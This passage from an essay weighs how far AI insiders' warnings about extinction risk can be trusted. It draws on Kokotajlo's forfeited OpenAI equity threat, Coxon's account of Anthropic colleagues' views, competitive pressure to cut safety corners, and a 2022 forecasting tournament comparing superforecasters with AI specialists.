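Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing shares he already owned when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it and threatened to cancel the shares of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it, and he kept his shares.

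Sacrifices like these are good evidence that a person is sincere. They also make the charge of capture implausible in that person's case, since someone who has left a company gains little from rules that protect it. But sincere people can be wrong, and resigning can bring fame and a new career as well as losses.

Coxon also made separate claims about what his colleagues believe and about whether AI will kill everyone. He was in a good position to report his colleagues' beliefs, and one of them confirmed his account. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI under control, replied that "Jacob is correct here". But agreement inside one company is weak evidence that AI will in fact kill everyone. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices,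 and a company that attracts worried people will employ many of them even if the danger is small.

His account supports the view that the danger comes from a conflict between what is safe for everyone and what each company needs to do to keep up. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected a company under pressure to race to "cut corners" eventually. More thoughtful employees would not remove this conflict, and some of the most thoughtful may resign.

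Forlini objects that Coxon did not say what people should do about the danger. This is a fair complaint about the post as a guide to policy, but Coxon could be right about the danger without knowing how to address it.

Asking only people with no stake in AI might avoid the problem of self-interest, and the 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy used came close to doing this. Most of its superforecasters did not work in the field. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the AI specialists' median was 3 per cent. But the superforecasters, who had less of a stake in AI, made the larger error about how fast it would improve. They expected an AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems did it in July 2025.
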